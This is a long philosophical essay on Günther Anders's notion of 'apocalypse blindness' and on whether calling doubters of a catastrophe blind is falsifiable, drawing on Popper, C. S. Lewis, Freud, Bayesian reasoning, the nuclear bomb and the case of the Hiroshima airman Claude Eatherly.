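# Apocalypse blindness: diagnosing people who doubt a catastrophe

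## What the charge of blindness claims, and what makes a diagnosis unfalsifiable

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, used the term "apocalypse blindness" for people's inability to imagine, feel or fear the end of humanity in proportion to the danger. He set out the idea in 1956 in *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Benjamin Brewer (2026) notes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers who write about extinction are now rediscovering him.

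The idea of apocalypse blindness includes an explanation for disagreement, since people who cannot see a danger may doubt it for that reason. This explanation is sometimes right, because people have missed real dangers before. But anyone can use it against anyone who disagrees with them, even when the danger does not exist, as when a preacher who wrongly predicts the end of the world calls his doubting neighbours blind.

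In a story by Anders, retold in e-flux's *Unworldliness*, an evil gnome "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his own blindness. If a doctor asked the man whether he could see, he would sincerely say yes. A sighted man would give the same answer, so the doctor couldn't tell them apart by their answers alone. Writers on climate change and artificial intelligence have since explained doubt much as Anders did, and some doubters have diagnosed these writers in turn. Some of these explanations are claims about human limits that a researcher could check, while others only recast a disagreement about facts as a defect in the person who disagrees.

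### The forecast and the diagnosis

In this report, a warner is someone who says that a catastrophe is likely enough to demand action, and a doubter is someone who thinks the threat is unreal, improbable or overstated. A warner who accuses doubters of blindness makes two claims. The first, the forecast, is that the catastrophe may or will happen. The second, the diagnosis, is that doubters doubt the forecast because of some limit or defect in themselves.

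Whether someone can imagine a catastrophe and whether it will happen are separate questions. A man who has never managed to picture a nuclear war may be right that none will come in his lifetime. A woman who has thought hard about the arsenals and doubts the danger for sensible reasons may still die in a nuclear war.

The forecast and the diagnosis of those who doubt it can also differ in whether they are testable. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail before the end of the rainy season, and adds that the townspeople doubt it because they have buried their fear. The end of the season will settle the forecast, but the townspeople's reactions can't settle the diagnosis. If they stay calm, the engineer can say they have buried the fear well, and if they lose their temper, that it is breaking through. Now suppose someone says that humanity will destroy itself sooner or later, and gives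 no date. No number of peaceful years counts against that forecast. But if the same person adds that people worry hardly more about a million deaths than about a thousand, a psychologist can test that claim by describing the smaller disaster to one group of volunteers and the larger one to another.

So good evidence for the diagnosis does not support the forecast. If the psychologist finds that people feel very little about very large numbers, that finding is about people, and it gives us no reason to change our estimate of the chance of a nuclear war.

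### What "blind" can mean

The word "blindness" causes some of the trouble because it covers at least three conditions. One is ignorance. In July 1945, almost nobody in Hiroshima knew that an atomic bomb existed. People in this position need information, and they are not disputing anything.

Anders was mostly concerned with people who know but do not feel. The Anders scholar Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes him on the gap between doing and feeling: people can bomb hundreds of thousands of others but cannot mourn them enough. This may be a serious failing, but someone in this condition can still agree with the warner about the world. Both might put the odds of nuclear war this century at 20%, for example, even though one of them carries on as usual.

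Other people know about the weapons, can imagine them vividly, and may have lost sleep over them as children, but judge the danger improbable because they think deterrence will hold. Their disagreement with those who expect a catastrophe is about facts, and only evidence about governments, arsenals and accidents can show who is closer to right.

A warner who uses one word for all of this can easily show that a doubter is numb and then treat the doubter's judgment as explained. Numbness may produce the low estimate, if people rate as improbable whatever they fail to picture. But that causal claim needs its own evidence. The same tendency could also produce estimates that are too high, since some people picture a catastrophe too easily and overrate its probability.

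Anders's version is also hard to use against doubters in particular. In a passage that Dawsey quotes, Anders wrote that "nobody is immune" from the gap, whatever their rank or status. The warner has the same limit, so the gap alone cannot explain why the warner believes in the danger and the doubter does not.

### Theories that explain their own critics

The best-known complaint about explanations of this sort comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, a lecture he first gave at Cambridge in 1953. In Vienna in 1919, Popper had worked with Alfred Adler, who traced human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child whose case did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler explained it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that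 the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

Popper suspected that the thousand earlier cases were no better as evidence than this one, because Adler had interpreted each of them using his theory and then counted it as support. To show how little such confirmations meant, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation, in which a forbidden drive is redirected to a noble end. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that would contradict either theory.

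Admirers saw this as a strength. Popper contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could photograph such stars during an eclipse, and if they had found no shift, Einstein would have been wrong.

Popper also noticed that the admirers saw anyone they failed to convince as "people who did not want to see the manifest truth", either because it went against their class interest or because they had repressions that no analyst had yet treated.

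Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and he did not conclude that they were mistaken. He also thought that an untestable idea may become testable later. He asked that the parties agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. By the same standard, a warner who calls doubters blind should name something a doubter could say or do that would show the doubter is not blind.

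C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, made a related complaint in the 1940s about what he called Bulverism. Worldview Bulletin reprints his story of Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. The boy concluded that he didn't need to refute an opponent and could simply assume the opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. According to a line that appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), the Bulverist attributes his opponent's beliefs to causes but claims to have reasons for his own.

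Lewis accepted that psychology could help explain a mistaken belief, but he wanted the belief checked first. Suppose a man has done his accounts and believes that he has money in the bank. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking must first check the arithmetic, as Lewis insists in the passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes. The man's wishes are irrelevant if the arithmetic is right, but if it is wrong, it may be worth asking what led him astray.

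The habit Lewis mocked comes naturally. *Vindicating Science*, an essay on the social side of science, points out that nobody wonders how a neighbour came to believe that dolphins are mammals. People look for the causes of a belief when they already think it false or foolish, so a person who asks why everybody doubts some danger has often already decided that the doubt is a mistake.

Still, Lewis's rule suits arguments better than testimony. If a doubter argues that a nuclear war would leave survivors, the argument should be judged on its merits, and the doubter's state of mind is irrelevant. But very often nobody is offering an argument. People take comfort from noticing that their neighbours, or most physicists, are not worried. They are then treating other people's calm as evidence of safety, so it is fair to ask whether those people would recognise the danger if it were real. If they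 wouldn't, their calm is very weak evidence.

### Freud's "resistance"

Some people diagnose their critics when an argument is going badly, while others start from premises that already contain the diagnosis. In his doctoral thesis, *Here be Dragons*, Maarten Boudry (2011) describes a distinction he developed with the philosopher Johan Braeckman. An immunizing strategy is an argument that people bring in from outside a belief system to protect it from criticism and evidence. An epistemic defence mechanism gives the same protection but is a structural feature of the system. Astrologers, for instance, tend to make predictions so vague that something will always fit them. Boudry is inclined to count this as a strategy because nothing in astrology requires the vagueness.

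Freud's treatment of his critics is the standard example of a defence mechanism. According to his theory, people resist becoming aware of certain wishes, which psychoanalysis tries to uncover. On this view, critics of psychoanalysis will put up the same resistance as patients, and Freud wrote that this resistance "finds it easy to disguise itself as an intellectual rejection". As Boudry observes, this is more than a debating trick. If Freud was right about the mind, we should expect disguised resistance from his opponents.

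Filip Buekens and Boudry (2011), in *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience*, show how widely Freud applied the method. He held that every dream fulfils a wish. One of his patients dreamt that she had to spend her holidays with a mother-in-law she despised, which looks like a counterexample. Freud replied that she wished him to be wrong, and that the dream had fulfilled this wish. When patients rejected an interpretation, he called this resistance. When their dreams supported his view, he could attribute that to a desire to comply with the analyst. When a symptom failed to appear on schedule, or appeared without the expected history, he could appeal to the quantity of libido (roughly, sexual energy) in the patient. He admitted that nobody could measure this quantity and that he could only postulate it after the illness had appeared.

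The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that critics should distinguish a theory from the obstinacy of its defenders, since psychoanalysis might be falsifiable even if psychoanalysts refuse to look at the evidence. Boudry accepts this point but asks who has the authority to decide where the theory ends and the excuses begin. He also concedes that his own distinction blurs, because an excuse becomes part of the doctrine if believers repeat it for long enough.

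The charge of apocalypse blindness comes in both forms. An engineer's estimate of the risk of an accidental missile launch contains no claims about the psychology of people who dispute it. If she answers an objection by calling the objector blind, a listener can ignore the remark and keep the estimate. Anders, by contrast, began from the limits of the human imagination, which imply that most people will fail to take in the bomb, so his theory predicts disbelief. He may well have been right, but the disbelief is weak confirmation, since people would also disbelieve if there were nothing to fear.

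### The case for letting theories resist

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to criticize theories for being self-sealing, meaning that their holders count every possible response as support. They have mostly discussed conspiracy theories, whose believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Their reply starts from a widely accepted point in the philosophy of science, that nobody can test a theory in isolation. An observation that conflicts with a theory counts against the theory and its background assumptions together, including assumptions about the instruments and about what else exists. A scientist may reasonably give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Since a determined defender can rescue any theory this way,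 they argue, conspiracy theories cannot be faulted merely because their believers can do the same.

Real conspirators do hide evidence. Brian Keeley, whose 1999 paper critics of conspiracy theories often cite, pointed out that strict falsificationists would have given up on Watergate too early. Believers also don't dismiss all the evidence they are shown. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system, which offered counterevidence tailored to each person's theory, reduced belief by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The philosophers who take this view conclude that we should judge each theory on its own merits.

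M. Giulia Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, defends the complaint. She argues that someone who believes in a conspiracy should expect some planted evidence, but that this expectation cannot justify resisting all contrary evidence. That leaves open how to tell a reasonable rescue of a theory from an unreasonable one. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis that Saves the Day*, is more useful here than either side's general principle because he looks at what limits the use of an excuse. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to repeat the success of Neptune by proposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, disturbed Mercury's orbit. They soon dropped the idea, mainly because nobody could explain why they couldn't see the planet. Some believers in telepathy, on the other hand, hold that sceptical observers give off a negative force that cancels psychic powers. They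 can use this to explain any failed experiment, without having to mention it when an experiment succeeds.

The defenders of conspiracy theorising seem to be right that, in general, calling a diagnosis of blindness self-sealing does not refute it. Calling a doubter blind does not refute the doubt either, and both remarks can serve as excuses for not looking at the case. But Boudry's question can still test a single case, by asking whether the warner brings up the limits of the imagination only when somebody disagrees. People who share the warner's alarm have the same limits. A warner who never asks whether those limits could also have produced the alarm is using blindness much as the telepathists use their negative force.

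### How much one person's doubt is worth

If many people really are blind, as the diagnosis says, we can use Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much that helps the warner's forecast. The rule gives an exact answer once we supply numbers, though the ones here are only illustrative.

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real, and people who see clearly doubt real threats 30% of the time and unreal ones 90% of the time. The probability that the threat is real and such a person doubts it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that it is unreal and the person doubts it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The person's doubt therefore lowers the probability that the threat is real from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%.

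Now let blindness be common, so that people doubt even a real threat 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%. This is a large gain for the warner, because doubt that would have halved the probability now barely moves it. It still moves it down, though, and small movements add up. Ten doubters of this kind, if they made up their minds independently, would bring the probability to about 24%. (Neighbours who all read the same newspaper have not made up their minds independently, and ten of them count for less than ten.)

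Doubt would raise the probability only if people doubted real threats more often than unreal ones. The last row of the table shows the case where they do, by a small margin.

| | Doubt a real threat | Doubt an unreal threat | Probability after one person doubts | Probability after one person agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see clearly | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| Blindness is common | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
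| Real threats provoke more doubt | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The assumption in the last row might hold for some dangers, if they are so frightening that people deny them precisely because they are real. Freud believed something similar about painful truths. But this is a strong claim about human beings, and as the final column shows, a warner who takes each doubter as a sign that the threat is real must also take each convert as a sign that it is not.

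The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how often people give each response, always equals the starting 50%. If one response raises the probability, the other must lower it, so Freud was wrong to count both a patient's assent and a patient's refusal as support.

Doubt can support the diagnosis while counting against the forecast. Suppose people are equally likely to see clearly or to be mostly blind, whether or not the threat is real, and nobody knows which. One person's doubt then raises the probability that blindness is common from 50% to 59%, and lowers the probability of the threat from 50% to 38%. A warner who cites widespread doubt as a sign of blindness may be right about the blindness and still have a weaker case for the catastrophe than before.

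The argument depends on where the 80% figure comes from. A warner who gets it by counting the people who doubt this threat has assumed that the threat is real, which is what the doubters deny. To discount the doubters without assuming the point in dispute, the warner has to get the figure from elsewhere, for example from floods and epidemics that people dismissed before they happened.

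## Günther Anders on the bomb, 1956–1957

Anders based his diagnosis on a general account of what human beings can make, imagine and feel, not on how many people disagreed with him. If that account is right and a warner applies it evenly, it could give independent grounds for discounting other people's calm.

Anders published his argument about the bomb three times in about two years. *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), the German original of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, devoted some ninety pages to the bomb and the roots of apocalypse blindness. In spring 1956 the American magazine *Dissent* printed a much shorter English version, *Reflections on the H Bomb*. A year later, *Commandments in the Atomic Age* recast the argument as instructions to the reader, whose first thought on waking was to be "Atom". According to Aphelis, the commandments also appear in *Burning Conscience*,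 the book of his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, the Hiroshima airman whom doctors declared mentally ill.

### The Promethean gap

Anders began his argument by dividing history into three ages, which he captioned: all men are mortal, all men are killable, and mankind as a whole is killable. He associated the second age with the extermination camps and the third with the bomb. He reasoned that if everyone died, nobody would be left to remember those who had died before, so the past would vanish along with the future.

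People had acquired this power without any matching growth in their other abilities. Anders called the difference the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave fire to mankind. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a large city, but when they try to imagine the result, they get only a blurred picture of smoke, blood and rubble. They can feel or answer for even less. In one of his formulas, people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent at most one. Anders also called modern man an inverted Faust. Goethe's hero suffered because his knowledge and power fell short of his boundless longings, while people now know and produce more than they can imagine or feel. Dawsey raises the same question about artificial intelligence.

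Anders expected that some readers might see the gap he described as only the familiar difference between abstract thought and the senses, which can take in less. He replied that this was a different gap, because destroying a city is not abstract thought and imagining its ruins is not perception. He also granted that unequal capacities are normal and probably useful, since each has its own job. For example, a surgeon who felt every patient's pain in full would be unable to operate.

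Anders thought the trouble starts when the capacities grow so far apart that they no longer deal with the same things. In his example, an interviewer asked a bomber pilot what he had been thinking about on his mission, and the pilot said he couldn't get his mind off the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders admitted that this might have been cynicism, and one remark is weak evidence about pilots, let alone about mankind. His more serious example was the man who worked in an extermination camp and was a good father at home. Such a man did not struggle with himself, because he never connected his work with his life at home.

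Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that human reason has limits and goes wrong when it tries to reach beyond possible experience. Anders thought that feeling has limits in the same sense, and proposed a "Critique of Pure Feeling" to find out how much people are able to feel, without judging them morally. He only proposed this critique, and he relied on examples that he expected readers to recognise in themselves, rather than deriving the limits as Kant had, from a long argument about what makes experience possible.

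Anders consistently put the number of dead a person can imagine at about ten, but his figure for the number a person can kill without difficulty varied between thousands, tens of thousands and a hundred thousand. Elsewhere he set no fixed limits, and wrote that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence. These were illustrations, and psychologists only later ran experiments on the question.

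Fear is one of the feelings that fall short. In *Reflections*, Anders wrote that fear ought to paralyse people or keep them in constant alarm. In the long essay, he reported looking for it and finding none, not even the moderate amount an influenza epidemic would cause.

This complaint requires a standard for the right amount of fear, and Anders based his on the size of the danger, without estimating its probability. A doubter can answer that fear should depend on both. Even so, the possible loss is so large that someone who thought such a war very unlikely could still have been much too calm. About 2.8 billion people were alive in 1956. If the chance of a war that killed them all was one in a thousand, the expected loss (the number of deaths multiplied by the chance) was 2.8 million, which is in the range of a bad influenza pandemic. But the complaint always depends at least partly on the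 forecast. By this measure, it would not apply to someone who put the chance at one in a billion, because the expected loss would then be about three people.

The gap also gives some support to the forecast itself. Evidence about people's feelings is usually no evidence about the danger, but the feelings of those who control the bombs can affect whether they use them. Anders argued that murdering one person is far harder than dropping a bomb on countless people, because a killer's inhibitions depend on his being able to picture the consequences. In *Commandments* he put this as a rule: the more boundless the deed, the smaller the hindrance. The division of labour makes matters worse, since each specialist conscientiously performs one small step and nobody feels responsible for the whole.

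If Anders was right that people cannot feel the deaths of millions, one restraint on nuclear war is missing. How much that matters depends on the other restraints. People who trusted deterrence expected a head of government to hold back because he and his country would be destroyed in return, not out of grief for a million foreigners. Anders accepted that people can fear their own deaths, although he added that believers in progress avoid thinking about them. Deterrence therefore relies largely on a fear that people can still feel. Numbness to mass death is not enough to make it fail, though it may still fail for other reasons, such as an accident or a false alarm.

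### Fear that did not count

The obvious objection to Anders in the 1950s was that people were already afraid. Writers on both sides of the Atlantic called the period an age of fear or anxiety. Anders called this a cliché, ideally suited to suppressing a fear that would match the threat, even when people spread it honestly. Taken alone, his reply seems to protect his view from counterevidence, because it treats the claim that people are afraid as something that keeps them from being afraid.

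Anders did have an independent reason for his diagnosis. In the long essay, he distinguished people who talk about fear from people who speak out of fear. Kierkegaard and Heidegger had made the word respectable among philosophers, and journalists had then made it a commodity, until it appeared in advertisements for sleeping pills in provincial newspapers. He thought people who used it were mostly showing that they were up to date. An investigator could check this without accepting the rest of his theory, by asking whether people left the cities, changed their votes or lost sleep, and comparing the answers with what people do in an epidemic.

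Anders's treatment of people who were frightened is harder to defend. He acknowledged meeting a few who were startled, but said they were startled mainly by discovering that they could not be afraid. He likewise attributed panic to the futility of people's attempts to respond, not to the danger. His account therefore treats calm people and, for the most part, frightened people as lacking fear, and he offered no way to tell this inability to feel fear from ordinary fear.

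Anders wrote that the mass campaigns against nuclear weapons confirmed how acute the danger was but did not prove that millions of people were anxiously expecting the end. The point about anxiety is fair, since people can sign a petition out of political conviction. But if the campaigns are evidence of an acute danger, that must be because the campaigners had recognised it, and to that extent they were not blind.

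Anders also doubted that agreeing with a warning proved a person grasped the danger. He described people who call out "I know, I know!" and tentatively suggested that they may do so in order not to have to know any more. A smoker who nods through a doctor's warning may be doing the same. Freud, however, had also discounted his patients' agreement when it suited him. A warner who distrusts both denial and agreement needs another way to judge whether someone grasps the danger, such as what the person does next.

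Anders wrote that nobody was panicking except the scientists, whose alarm he considered the first case of apocalyptic fear among people who were not religious. This exception matters more than he allowed, because many of these scientists knew far more about the bomb than the public did. If knowledge had made them afraid, ignorance may explain some of the calm that he blamed on the limits of feeling. Anders did not pursue this possibility, and a few pages earlier he had written that nobody grasps the bomb adequately, however much they know about it.

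### Experts, tacticians and academic discussions

Anders wrote that anyone who tries to persuade the public that the bomb is a matter for politicians and soldiers only proves his own "moral incompetency". He was attacking the idea that the division of labour gives some people authority over the possible end of the world and deprives everyone else of the right to be afraid or to have a conscience. He was not treating a claim to expertise as evidence against the person who makes it, as the remark might suggest out of context. The idea can be rejected without calling anyone blind, because everyone would be among the victims and no training qualifies a general to decide on their behalf what risk of extinction is acceptable.

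That reason does not extend to questions of fact. Some people know more than others about how often warning systems give false alarms, or how a particular government behaves in a crisis. Anders nevertheless declared all human beings equally incompetent, though in practice he accepted the authority of an alarmed scientist while denying it to politicians and soldiers. In the long essay, he wrote that if anyone had been competent to judge the situation, it was Einstein, who had warned Italian atomic scientists that the spectre of general annihilation was growing ever clearer. That warning was a prediction about where the world was heading, which depends on politics as much as on physics. Anders therefore could not justify the exception just by saying that Einstein understood the bomb's effects, even though nobody is able to feel them.

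Anders also used the phrase "signs of blindness" more narrowly than it suggests, applying it to attempts to use the possible end of the world as a pawn in a political chess game. He argued that a means has to serve some end, and the effects of the bomb would destroy every end. The bomb therefore cannot be a means, and people who treat it as an ordinary weapon in their plans are making a mistake. A critic can dispute this argument without discussing anyone's psychology. It works for a war that destroys everything, but it is much weaker for a single bomb used against a fleet at sea, or for a threat that nobody ever has to carry out.

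Anders's reply to doubters who trusted deterrence ought to be the centre of his case, yet it takes up only a few sentences. He argued that no article has ever existed whose whole use lay in not being used. At best, some articles have occasionally gone unused, for example when the threat of using them was enough. Deterrence depends on such a threat. But the Americans had already used the bomb, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

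His qualification about threats concedes much of the case for deterrence, which is that the threat will go on being enough. Hiroshima is weak evidence against that case, because Japan had no bomb to reply with. Anders may still have been right that such threats must fail sooner or later, but he did not argue the point at length. He called people cunning seducers if they defended the bomb as a pure deterrent, and he told his readers to sabotage any discussion that treated the atomic menace from an exclusively tactical viewpoint. A reader who followed that instruction would seldom hear the best case against his forecast. Of all his advice, this comes closest to protecting the belief from criticism in practice, though the theory of the gap does not require it.

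Anders's remark that "Academic discussions are pointless here" is more innocent than it sounds. He was writing about whether people can stretch their capacity to feel, and he did not know the answer. The capacity might be limited from the start, in which case there would be no hope. He thought only repeated attempts, which he called spiritual exercises, could settle the question. He was asking readers to test his doctrine on themselves, so he was probably not trying to protect it.

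The trial is poorly designed because nobody can check its results. In the long essay, Anders said that he could not give concrete instructions for the exercises. He could describe only the moment before they begin, when a person tries to rouse an unwilling imagination and a lazy heart. He said that nobody can put what follows into words. Two people who had tried the exercises would therefore have no way to compare results. Someone who finished them still thinking nuclear war unlikely could not prove that he had done them properly, though Anders never said that such a person must have failed.

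### The gnome and the chair

The parable of the gnome comes from another essay in *The Obsolescence of Man*, on radio and television. The gnome keeps a blind man in one dream after another and makes him forget what it was like to perceive real things. Anders used the parable to explain how broadcasting gives people a comfortable picture of the world, so that they fail to notice how cut off from the world they have become.

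Applied to the bomb, the parable implies that people lack fear and are also unable to notice that they lack it. The phrase "age of fear" could keep them from noticing, as the dreams do in the parable, because someone who believes he is already afraid has no reason to ask whether he is. Anders did not make this connection, but it fits his complaint about the phrase.

Whether the diagnosis in the parable can be disproved depends on which tests the doctor will accept. The man's sincere answers are worthless as evidence, but the doctor can put a chair in his way and see whether he walks into it. If the doctor insists that even a man who steps round the chair is only dreaming that he did so, no test can disprove the diagnosis. A comparable test is hard to find for nuclear war, since a full test would be the war itself. False alarms and accidents come closest. A person who had been sure that none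 would happen, and who forgets each one as soon as it is over, has in a sense failed the test.

e-flux compares the gnome's victim to psychotic patients as the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan described them. A neurotic patient can still express what he has repressed, as a blind man can tell you that he is blind, but in psychosis even that acknowledgement is missing. The comparison suits the tale. It also makes the tale more dangerous to use in an argument, because few people ask a psychotic patient whether he agrees with the diagnosis.

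Anders was more careful about his audience than the parable suggests. He addressed the television essay only to consumers who had at some time been perplexed during or after a broadcast and had asked themselves what they were really doing, so he evidently thought the dreams were sometimes interrupted.

### How Anders could see

Anders held that everyone is blind, so he had to explain how anyone could notice the blindness. He had a respectable answer, at least for the part about feeling. He wrote "we" throughout and counted himself among the blind. He also said he had not reached a point from which anyone could map the subject reliably.

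Anders could detect numbness without estimating the odds of a war. A man can learn from a test card that he is colour-blind. In the same way, he can read that a bomb killed a hundred thousand people, notice that he feels about as much as he would have felt about a hundred, and conclude that his feelings have not kept up. This is Anders's best defence, because his main claim is about feeling and imagination, and readers can check it against themselves. Dries and Walker (2023), reviewing his collected atomic essays in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, also find him unusually reflective and self-critical. He sometimes said in those essays that he was setting out a difficulty and had no solution to offer.

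The defence does not cover judgment, for a reason Anders himself gave. In the long essay he said that people can expand their making and thinking as far as they like, while imagination expands much less and feeling seems almost rigid. Estimating the chance of a war is a kind of thinking, so the gap gives grounds to suspect a doubter's calm but not the doubter's reasoning.

Anders argued that people did not believe in the end because generations of faith in automatic progress had left them unable to conceive of a bad ending. This is more promising as a testable claim, because not everyone has shared that faith. He thought no generation before the eighteenth century would have been so badly prepared, and pointed out that minor events, or mere omens, had once set off waves of mass excitement about the end of the world.

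But the world did not end on any of those occasions. If earlier generations had a greater capacity for apocalyptic fear, it led to false alarms, and the comparison gives no reason to think that people who fear the end more readily are better at telling when it is near. Anders also made the claim hard to test on individuals. He held that faith in progress still shapes people who have given it up, because attitudes change more slowly than opinions. A doubter who expects no nuclear war therefore cannot rebut the diagnosis by saying that he thinks history is going badly.

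Anders' defence of exaggeration again raises the question of whether he could see the danger himself. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists exaggeration among his philosophical methods. In the essay on the bomb, he argued that because his contemporaries avoided the subject and played it down, a truthful account had to exaggerate it by as much as they understated it. But a writer would need to know the true size of the danger to do this, and Anders had just said that he could not map it. A reader who concludes that he overstates the danger may be blind to it, or may be accepting his own statement that he exaggerates.

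### From a limit to a symptom

Anders moved from saying that people cannot feel the danger to treating their disagreement as a symptom, and the shift is easiest to see just after the quotation from Einstein. He asked how people react to such news when they read it in the papers, and answered that they do not react at all. He considered courage and stoicism as explanations, rejected them, and concluded that people lack imagination and are blind to the apocalypse. He did not consider that some readers thought Einstein was wrong, or that others agreed with him and could think of nothing useful to do. Because he left these people out, he could give every inactive newspaper reader the same diagnosis.

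Anders made a similar argument near the start of the essay. He wrote that people do not want to admit the question of whether mankind will survive because they are blind to the apocalypse and afraid of fear, but that the question is real because it is the bomb itself. The bomb's existence proves that the question arises, but it does not settle the answer. Someone who replies that mankind will probably survive has admitted the question.

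Anders also moved from saying that people cannot fear enough to suggesting that they refuse to. He said that the incompetence of those who control the bomb is not their fault, and traced it to the gap that everyone shares. Two pages later he told the reader not to be a coward and to have the courage to be afraid. Anders could reply that he was only asking people to try, since he had left open whether they could succeed. But "coward" is an odd word for someone who may be unable to do what you ask, and a doubter who hears it will reasonably take it as an attack on his character.

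The name "apocalypse blindness" makes these steps easy to miss because it is what Dries and Walker call an umbrella term, covering failures of both thought and feeling. In other essays Anders also wrote of "apocalypse laziness" and "apocalypse indifference", which at least distinguish people who cannot grasp the danger from people who have stopped trying to.

Dries and Walker think that Anders's warnings faded partly because the apocalypse he predicted did not arrive. His forecast had no date, so this does not refute it. Anders also insisted that the danger would remain even if every bomb were destroyed, because people would still know how to build one. He wanted to prevent nuclear war, so decades without one are what he hoped for, as well as what a doubter would have expected. Dries and Walker in effect accuse Anders of his own blindness when they add that anyone so fixed on a single atomic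 finale could easily overlook the many catastrophes that had already happened or were under way.

Anders had already been diagnosed himself. In the introduction to the book, he described a conference where he had criticised the worldwide flood of images in magazines, films and television, and a man in the audience had called him a "romantic reactionary". Anders pressed him to explain. The man said that to draw attention to such effects is to criticise them, that criticism disrupts industry and sales, and that disrupting progress is by definition reactionary. He called Anders romantic for stubbornly insisting on a humane conception of man. None of this bore on whether Anders was right about the images. Anders then diagnosed the man in turn, writing that Germans were especially fond of equating critics with reactionaries because the principles of National Socialism were not dead in Germany.

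## Claude Eatherly, the Hiroshima airman declared mentally ill

In June 1959 Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former major in the American air force who was a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Most of Anders's examples were people who felt too little about the bomb, but Eatherly's doctors believed that he felt too much. Anders had read about him in *Newsweek*. According to *The Myth of Major Eatherly* (Bryden, 1962), a psychiatrist said in the magazine that Eatherly seemed to be committing crimes so that society would punish him for Hiroshima. Anders explained the crimes in much the same way, but he told Eatherly that his distress was a sign of moral health, and he came to argue that the people who felt nothing were the abnormal ones.

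### From Hiroshima to Waco

On 6 August 1945 Eatherly, aged twenty-six, flew a weather plane over Hiroshima about 45 minutes before the bomb fell. He reported that the target was clear, then turned for home, so he never saw the explosion. He left the air force in 1947 and went to work for an oil company in Houston.

In his foreword to *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), a collection of the two men's letters, the journalist Robert Jungk wrote that Eatherly took an overdose of sleeping pills in a New Orleans hotel in 1950, then went voluntarily to the Waco hospital for six weeks. In 1953 he went to prison for forging a small cheque. He then staged a hold-up in Dallas and took nothing. He later cut his wrist, and his wife said she would divorce him unless he accepted treatment. Doctors at Waco gave him insulin injections several times a week for six months, but the marriage ended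 anyway. According to *Post-War Reactions of A-Bomber Pilots*, a newspaper report from December 1960, a court found him not guilty, by reason of insanity, of robbing two Texas post offices. A government psychiatrist testified that guilt over Hiroshima had contributed to his mental troubles.

Anders and Eatherly wrote to each other for two years without meeting. In October 1960 Eatherly walked out of the hospital. A policeman arrested him in Dallas that December, and in January 1961 a jury heard the doctors' evidence and recommended that he be sent back. He escaped again, and in February 1962 Anders told American readers that Eatherly had been free for half a year.

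There were reasons to be suspicious of the confinement. Eatherly had been a voluntary patient for much of this time but could not get out. He wrote that his doctor had told him to stop writing against nuclear weapons, and had said that the hospital took orders from the Air Force and the State Department. Bryden found the book extremely distasteful and accepted that Eatherly might be exaggerating, but he thought the American authorities owed the public an explanation. Even proof of political pressure would not show that Eatherly was well, because a government can lock up a sick man for political reasons.

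### Anders reverses the diagnosis

Anders and the psychiatrists agreed more than he acknowledged, since both thought that Eatherly felt guilty about Hiroshima and that his guilt helped to explain his crimes. They disagreed about whether the guilt was a symptom. The psychiatrists called it a "guilt complex". Anders objected that they had examined Eatherly's reaction and ignored what he was reacting to. In an open letter to President Kennedy, he compared them to people who watch a man being clubbed to death and note only that he is screaming unusually loudly.

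This is a good objection. A doctor who calls a patient's guilt excessive must have some idea of how much guilt would be right, and medical training doesn't supply one for a man who helped to destroy a city. (The same problem arises with people whom others now diagnose for fearing AI.)

Anders explained the crimes as a search for punishment. The public had celebrated Eatherly for something he felt was a crime, and nobody would punish him for it, so he committed offences that a court would recognise. Anders thought Eatherly was trying to feel what he had done and was bound to fail, since nobody can repent 200,000 deaths. This was another example of the Promethean gap, but Eatherly had noticed it in himself.

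Anders then diagnosed others, including Harry Truman, who had ordered the bombing. When a reporter asked Truman whether he regretted anything in his life, he mentioned only that he should have married earlier. Anders called this "soul blindness". He said psychologists used the term for reactions that are too weak, but neurologists had in fact used it for patients who can see an object but cannot recognise it. In the same letter, Anders complained that Eatherly's doctors were presenting half-truths in scientific vocabulary.

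Jungk went further and wrote that the bomb had turned its possessors into madmen in the most literal sense, and that they were all the more dangerous because they seemed to talk rationally. By this reasoning, a general could hardly convince Jungk of his sanity by talking rationally.

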